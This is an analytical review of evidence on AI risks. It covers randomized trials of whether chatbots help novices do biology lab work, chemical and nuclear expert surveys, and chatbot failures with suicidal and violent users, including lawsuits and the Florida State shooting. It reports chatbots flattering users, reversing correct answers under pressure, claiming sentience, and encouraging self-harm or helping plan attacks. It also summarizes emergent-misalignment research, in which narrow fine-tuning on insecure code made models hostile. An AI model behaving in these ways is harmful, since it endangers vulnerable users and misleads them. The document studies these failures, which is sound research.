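One of the few known plots in which somebody consulted a chatbot also involved a toxin. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor they accused of planning an attack for Islamic State. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online. Investigators concluded that the doctor had failed to isolate the toxin. Alexe cites an Indian assessment that lists more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since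 the late 1970s, none with mass casualties, because the people responsible generally produced only crude preparations. The Gujarat case fits that pattern, and it does not show that the advice brought the doctor closer to success.

Tests of chemical knowledge are also less extensive than those for biology. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) used a standard set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions in biology, 408 in chemistry and no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon added a test in which the model had to recognise chemicals from images of their structure and decide whether answering would be safe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its biological assessment on a study with human participants and tests of knowledge, agents and refusals. Its chemical test is multiple-choice, and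 the report acknowledges that a higher score "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability".

One exception is the study in the *Threshold Exceedance Framework*, which measured uplift with human participants in all four CBRN domains. The Amazon researchers present the study mainly as a demonstration of their method and note that results from different CBRN evaluations are hard to compare.

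Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, who broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to help people who already have expertise and resources more than it helps beginners. For chemical weapons, they thought AI could assist with design and planning, but that obtaining materials and handling them safely would remain difficult. For nuclear weapons, the fundamental obstacle was still fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion.

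These are reasonable judgements, but the samples were small. Between 17 and 34 people answered each core chemical question, and between 20 and 42 answered each nuclear one. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka published the results in September 2025, so the respondents had not seen the models of 2026. The survey had no section on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

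## Whether access to AI makes people more able to do dangerous biology

The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected AI to help experts more than beginners, but opinions cannot show how much a chatbot helps someone in a laboratory. Researchers measure that with uplift trials, which work much like drug trials. They randomly assign people to a treatment group with AI or a control group without it, give both groups the same task, and compare how many succeed. If people chose their own group, the most skilled might all choose AI, and researchers could not separate its effect from their skill.

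The control group normally has internet access, and the researchers choose the main outcome before they see any results. A trial that measures 20 things will often show the group with AI ahead on several of them by luck, and a researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report only those.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they need a harmless task that takes similar skills. Choosing that task is difficult. If nearly everyone in the control group can do it, AI can't raise the success rate much. If hardly anyone in either group can do it, there are too few successes to compare.

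### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind up to then. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For help, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what AI could contribute if that safeguard failed.

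The study's stand-in was the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, split into separate tasks that used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but had to work out the methods themselves. Their only teaching was safety training and, before the random assignment, a four-hour introduction to AI. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

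The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). This result is no evidence that AI helped, because if AI made no difference, a trial like this would still produce a result at least as favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

### What nine successes can rule out

With only nine successes in total, the result is also weak evidence that AI did not help. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. By Wilson's method, which suits small counts, the interval is 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group. The two can be combined to find the largest plausible advantage for AI, in percentage points:

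−1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) ≈ 6.9

The same calculation in the other direction gives −9.9, so access to AI might have enabled about seven more novices in every 100 to finish, or prevented about ten from finishing.

This makes a very large effect implausible. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap of 21.6 points. But the success rate with AI could still be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it, so a doubling remains possible. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Three more successes in the AI group would have turned its slight deficit into an apparent gain of more than a third.

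### Signs of a modest benefit

The individual tasks had more successes and are therefore more informative. The percentages come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial. Converted into people, they look like this:

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
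|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded at this task with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). However, this was one of several comparisons, and the P value was not adjusted for that.

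Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. These steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who never starts a task is missing from all its later steps, so an early lead carries over. Their conclusion that AI gave a modest benefit seems about right, although chance could still explain the difference.

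A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, found a result in the same direction but is far too small to add much evidence. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had the internet alone. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time.

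After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group but describes only two successes. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results partly reflect their advice.

### What forecasters expected

The results of the Cambridge trial surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

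Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, so they greatly overestimated what beginners could do even without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups may be partly chance.

Learning the results changed the forecasters' opinions about the danger only slightly. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

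Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in novices' success would roughly double the forecast risk, which makes sense if an attack also depends on steps outside the laboratory and if people other than novices also pose a danger.

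In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the fivefold rise looks high now that a trial has shown that novices gained little from models that did very well on such tests.

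### Larger gains on a computer

Novices benefited much more from AI when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could consult several models from mid-2025, including some that Hong and colleagues' participants used.

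Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

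On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts using the internet scored 31%. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, and experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, in molecular biology, they scored 25% and the experts scored 33%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the scores do not show that AI made novices better virologists than the experts.

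The groups were also small. Ten people without a science background worked on the multiple-choice and written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The written test results could depend heavily on the abilities and habits of those ten people.

In one long virology task, the people with AI did no better than the control group (53% versus 58%). Both groups had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI gave no advantage because nobody had to search for it. If so, part of AI's advantage on other tasks came from helping people find the right information. Errors in running this task make that explanation uncertain.

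### Why the laboratory is harder

One reason for the gap is that the expert who writes a test question has already chosen the relevant details and used the right technical terms. At the bench, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details matter and describe them. Models can often help when given a photograph of a failed experiment, but 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

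Many laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that video was better for learning movements, such as handling cells without contaminating them. But experts had expected growing cells to be hard for this reason, and novices found it the easiest of the core tasks. It was also the one where AI helped most clearly, so tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

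A model may lack information about the equipment and materials in the room. While designing their pilot, the Los Alamos researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. In the Cambridge trial, the AI group submitted their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to request the right ones.

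Mistakes also take longer to correct in the laboratory than in a test, because correcting them can mean waiting several days for cells to grow or for a sample to come back from sequencing. Novices who had to pass several tasks in eight weeks could run out of time even if each mistake was fixable, and failing any core task meant failing the main outcome.

Novices were also poor judges of which answers to trust. In the computer-based study, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices would probably have done better if they had trusted the models more, though in the laboratory more trust could have hurt them.

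Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the advice itself in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the AI group in the Cambridge trial. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, deciding which of the supplied pieces to join and how.

Of the 29 people who used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempts, 12 finished the task, a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part. The original analysis gave a rate of 21% because it included all 56 people who had requested the right pieces. That lower rate suggested that poor hands-on skill had stopped most of the others, but many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones.

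Mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice at this stage, so part of the barrier was the AI's advice rather than the novices' lack of practical skill. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who found the right plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than average. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that a lack of practical skill will keep novices from being a serious risk, because developers can improve AI advice much faster than people can gain laboratory experience.

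### Whether newer models would help more

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly worded questions. If such a model had given the right plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If the number completing all three core tasks had also doubled, it would have been eight, or about 10% of the group.

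This calculation is rough and fairly optimistic, but it gives a reason to doubt the forecasts for a repeat of the trial. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They may have mistaken a weakness of particular models for a more lasting limit on how much AI can help beginners.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents running the latest models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice might not know enough to give such a hint.

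Agents were scored against what the laboratory had decided, so they could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. They were also planning new research, whereas the Cambridge trial required following an established method. Models may be much more useful for following an established method than these scores suggest.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier benchmarks, which used images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. The new tasks are a sensible improvement, but they still test the model rather than a person using it.

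In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This is strong evidence that a model can improve laboratory work, but the experiment did not compare people with and without AI, so it does not show how much a novice would gain.

Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request no longer needs manual skill, but it is still necessary, since people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of its failures. Turner points out that the work on AutoDNA does not show that novices could do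 anything dangerous with it.

By the time a trial of this length ends, the models it tested are no longer the newest. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, developers released four new frontier models while the Cambridge trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict practical ability. That would not catch a dangerous model before release. A developer could still tighten the safeguards afterwards on a model it runs itself, but not on an open-weight one.

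### Whether novices are the right people to study

There are fewer people with some training than novices, but they start much closer to success. The scientists in Anthropic's September report, for example, were already working in institutions. A trial of beginners could find little uplift even if AI gave real help to people who were more dangerous from the start.

A mid-2026 review of eleven uplift trials found that only two, the ones in Cambridge and Los Alamos, took place in a physical laboratory. Both used novices. The other trials measured written plans, predictions or answers to questions, and most were too small to give a clear result. They used such different tasks and scoring that averaging their results would mean little.

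In most of that review's studies of trained people, participants with access to AI did better than those without it. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' written answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. This difference was significant, but the people who reviewed the plans judged none fully workable.

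These results make uplift for experts plausible, and the OpenAI trial weakly suggests that it may be larger than for people with less training. But like other written tests, they don't show what would happen in the lab, where an expert's plan might fail for reasons nobody noticed on paper, or the expert might fix those problems without AI. Some of the evidence also comes from companies testing their own products, although a company that wants to sell its model has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous it is.

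METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because these trials will be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define in advance when the task is original research. The trials would also need closer oversight, since helping experts design something new could produce dangerous knowledge.

### What an average can hide

Even among novices, a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose AI does nothing for 90% of novices but raises the other 10%'s chance of success by 60 percentage points. The average gain would be six points, which the Cambridge trial could not rule out. This would worry a security agency far more than a six-point gain for everyone from a low starting level, because the few who benefited could become fairly likely to succeed.

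The trial suggests that some novices are much more able than others. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did with AI and five did without it. The same people tended to succeed at both tasks. Since this happened in both groups, it is evidence about differences between people, not about AI.

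Hong and colleagues examined whether some kinds of people gained more from AI than others, but only the cell-growing task had enough successes for this analysis. People who scored higher on a reasoning test did better at that task. The researchers found no clear sign that reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI changed how much the AI helped. Using it more did not predict success either. With 77 people in the AI group, the researchers could easily have missed a large benefit that only a handful received.

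A future trial could recruit only people who have already passed one of the easier tasks. More participants in both groups would probably finish, so a trial of the same size could detect a smaller effect. The participants would also be more like the people a security agency has most reason to worry about.

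## Dangerous recommendations to vulnerable and violent users

Anyone can act on bad advice about their own medicine, whereas most novices lack the skills to make a virus. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If they are right, the advice was dangerous because it was wrong and she trusted it.

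A chatbot can also give harmful advice by agreeing with whatever the user believes, or by missing signs of distress in a long conversation. These flaws matter most when the user is in crisis or thinking about hurting someone.

### Confident errors and agreement

Users get little warning when a model confabulates. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The sample is extreme, so the rate for ordinary users is probably much lower.

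Sycophancy can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test with medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Most sycophantic responses therefore did not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but a patient who disputes good medical advice has a real chance of getting the model to change it.

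Many personal questions have no correct answer to check a model's advice against. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a comparison of 11 widely used models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 participants discussed personal disputes with an AI. Even brief conversations with a sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. Since developers train models partly on users' approval, users can end up reinforcing the behaviour that misleads them.

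### Distress scattered through a conversation

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, and that Anthropic has described similar difficulties. This is partly because many filters look for alarming words in a single message. Someone who mentions sleeping badly, and ten messages later mentions not eating, may never write a message that looks alarming by itself.

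Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to test this. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five warning signs. Each scenario had two versions, one where the user mentioned all five signs in the 21st message of an everyday conversation and one where the user mentioned them one at a time over the same 21 messages. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, from gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task.

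| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered | Suggested at least some support, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The standard was demanding, so the last column matters. GPT-5.5 met the standard in only 3% of the scattered conversations but suggested some kind of support in 71%. Grok 4.3 did much worse, failing to acknowledge the distress at all in 57%.

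A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured the two Claude models tested. But a researcher scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and those scores agreed closely with the grader's. The gap between developers is also too large for slight favouritism to explain. A bigger limitation is that the models ran without the extra instructions, classifiers and memory that products add, so a product could do better or worse.

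Both versions had 21 messages, so the test measures the effect of scattering the signs, not of conversation length. To address length, Peart and colleagues cite a study that inserted suicidal statements at different points in therapy transcripts. Models flagged the statements less reliably the later they appeared.

Long conversations can also go wrong gradually. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes chatbots moving from comfort to over-assurance, and then to a role that resembles clinical authority. A filter that checks each reply separately could easily miss this shift because no single reply has to break a rule.

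A chatbot that recommends professional help must still respond if the user refuses it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 11 chatbots with up to ten refusals each. Four AI judges scored a sample of 200 replies. Depending on the judge, 50% to 63% of the replies asked about the user's safety, and 14.5% to 35% presented the chatbot itself as a source of support. Two judges left some replies unscored, which may explain part of the variation, but subtle failures are clearly harder to count than missing hotline numbers.

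### Harmful advice from unrelated training data

A model can learn to give harmful advice from training data that contain no advice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, for example malicious or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

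*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The model seems to have learned from the code's apparent purpose, roughly, that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

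According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), studies in 2025 reproduced the effect across model families and sizes, even when researchers trained only a tiny add-on to the model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

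One explanation is that a model already contains a harmful persona before fine-tuning, and that narrow bad examples strengthen it. The *Persona Subspace* study looked for this persona in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of directions in these activations. When the researchers removed that set during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model not trained on bad data, the rate rose as high as 45.4%.

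These interventions are good evidence that the shared directions can produce the behaviour, but researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. The effects also spread unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

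*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that these rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Finding a rate of 40.7% for financial data in one study and 20% for insecure code in another therefore does not show that financial data are twice as harmful.

Emergent misalignment can be a common cause of several harms. One batch of bad training data could lead a company's model to write insecure code, answer less honestly and give dangerous personal advice, which NIST's profile lists under separate risks. A team that tested only the model's code would miss the other two problems. If someone had planted the data, the case would also involve misuse. However, the evidence for this effect comes from experiments, and the lawsuits over real deaths mostly blame product design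 or a lack of safeguards.

### Suicides and the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Moore and colleagues count seven more suits against the company that November, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. The suits have continued in 2026. A Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). A California man alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

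All of these are allegations from complaints, which give one side's account and quote messages chosen by its lawyers. The suits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, have progressed further in court but have not settled the question of cause. In one case, a judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but that decision concerned a legal defence, not the cause of a death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families over teenagers' suicides, which leaves no finding in those cases about what the chatbot did.

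The logs that Moore and colleagues studied are better evidence of how chatbots behave in such conversations, because the researchers could read far more than the passages a lawyer would quote. The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked every one it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed that 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 expressed violent thoughts. The table shows how the chatbots responded. A single response may be counted in more than one row.

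| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about its most alarming figure, the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence. The introduction and chart put it at a third, but one passage gives 17%. That is almost exactly the rate at which the chatbots discouraged violence, so the 17% may be a mistake. Even 17% would be a serious failure. But the percentages come from people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how chatbots respond to suicidal users in general.

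Expressions of romantic interest may help explain why these conversations lasted so long. In the logs, after a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affectionate replies may have kept people talking, but the correlation could also arise because people who were already attached both talked longer and prompted more affection.

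Some users are both vulnerable and violent. One participant came to believe that the chatbot was sentient and that they had to kill OpenAI employees to stop a genocide. The participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A safeguard that considered only the user's danger to others, or only their danger to themselves, would have missed one of the two risks.

### The Florida State University shooting

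In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded five or six others (reports differ). The suspect has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*.

Court documents have made public some of the FSU shooting suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes one in which he was upset about a failed attempt to date someone, and the chatbot tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

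Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, goes much further, saying that ChatGPT advised the suspect on a gun, on ammunition, and on when to go to campus to encounter more people, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier based this on his prosecutors' initial review of the chat logs. He opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026 and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. His statement is a prosecutor's opinion, and opening an investigation does not mean that OpenAI has been charged.

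OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. The dispute may be more about whether the chatbot should have recognised where the questions were leading than about what it wrote. Most people who ask when a building is busy mean no harm, but the question is more worrying when it follows one about a shooting there.

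The state also filed a civil suit on 1 June under its consumer protection laws. According to a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *Флорида звинувачує OpenAI та Сем Альтмана у створенні небезпеки для дітей*, the 83-page complaint rests largely on news articles and other public reports, so it adds little independent evidence. In September, a federal judge returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state then asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). A victim's widow and a survivor have also sued.

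It is hard to judge what ChatGPT contributed to the Florida State shooting. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* compared the chat logs with the police timeline and found that the chatbot gave an answer about getting a shotgun to work less than three minutes before the first victim was shot. Despite its timing, the answer may not have helped the gunman carry out the attack, because the story carried by PBS describes him firing a handgun. It also came too late to have given him the idea, although earlier conversations could have influenced him.

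Less is known about other attacks. In February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. According to the summary reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT months earlier, and the company had banned the account without telling the police. The company therefore saw a warning sign, but this does not establish that ChatGPT helped with the attack.

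### Tests with users who signal violent intent

For its report *Killer Apps*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test 10 popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The tests produced 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*.

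Eight of the 10 chatbots regularly agreed to help, even though the researchers had made the violent intent fairly plain. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. One chatbot encouraged violence in seven test cases.

However, "eight in ten" is a share of chatbots, not of responses, so it doesn't mean that a violent user would get help 80% of the time. Gizmodo also found the test limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test's eighteen scenarios cannot cover everything dangerous people might ask, and the companies have since released newer models.

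Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on terrorist use of the internet, ran a larger test in 2026. It gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. In another 15% of cases, the model began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a tester who checked only the opening words would have counted 72% of the responses as refusals.

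This test used single prompts, so it did not measure what happens when a user's intent emerges over a conversation. It also did not measure whether people accomplished more with the model's help, so "usable" is a judgement about what a reader could do with the answers.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (November 2026) reported similar failures in a US Government Accountability Office test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

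### What would have happened without the chatbot

OpenAI has estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 150,000 and 70,000 people respectively. The company made these estimates from its own data, and automated labelling of such messages is unreliable. When Moore and colleagues checked the 81 messages that their AI model had labelled suicidal, they rejected the label for 12.

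So many people in crisis use chatbots that some would die soon after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A chat log found after a death is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, unless the replies were harmful. But at this scale, even a small effect would matter. Bad replies that led one in 10,000 of those 150,000 people to attempt suicide would cause 15 additional attempts a week, and good replies could prevent as many.

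It is also very difficult to say what a particular person would have done without the chatbot. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. If staff who met these people could not predict what they would do, a court will struggle to work out from a chat log what a user would have done.

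A chatbot might contribute differently to a shooting than to a suicide. Someone planning a shooting may already have the intention and want information, so it makes sense to ask about uplift, meaning whether the chatbot made the attacker more capable. There is little public evidence of this in the Florida case, since OpenAI argues that the facts were easy to find and at least one answer may have concerned a gun that the attacker did not fire. For a person in a suicidal crisis, information is probably less important than whether a reply strengthens or weakens the wish to act. A comparison with a search engine would miss most of that effect, because it would leave out the influence of a chatbot agreeing with someone over weeks of conversation.

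Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide. The nearest substitute is the experiments on personal disputes, which show that a chatbot's agreement can change what people intend to do. But refusing to apologise is very different from suicide or killing, and the experiments don't show how often a chatbot's agreement leads to those acts.

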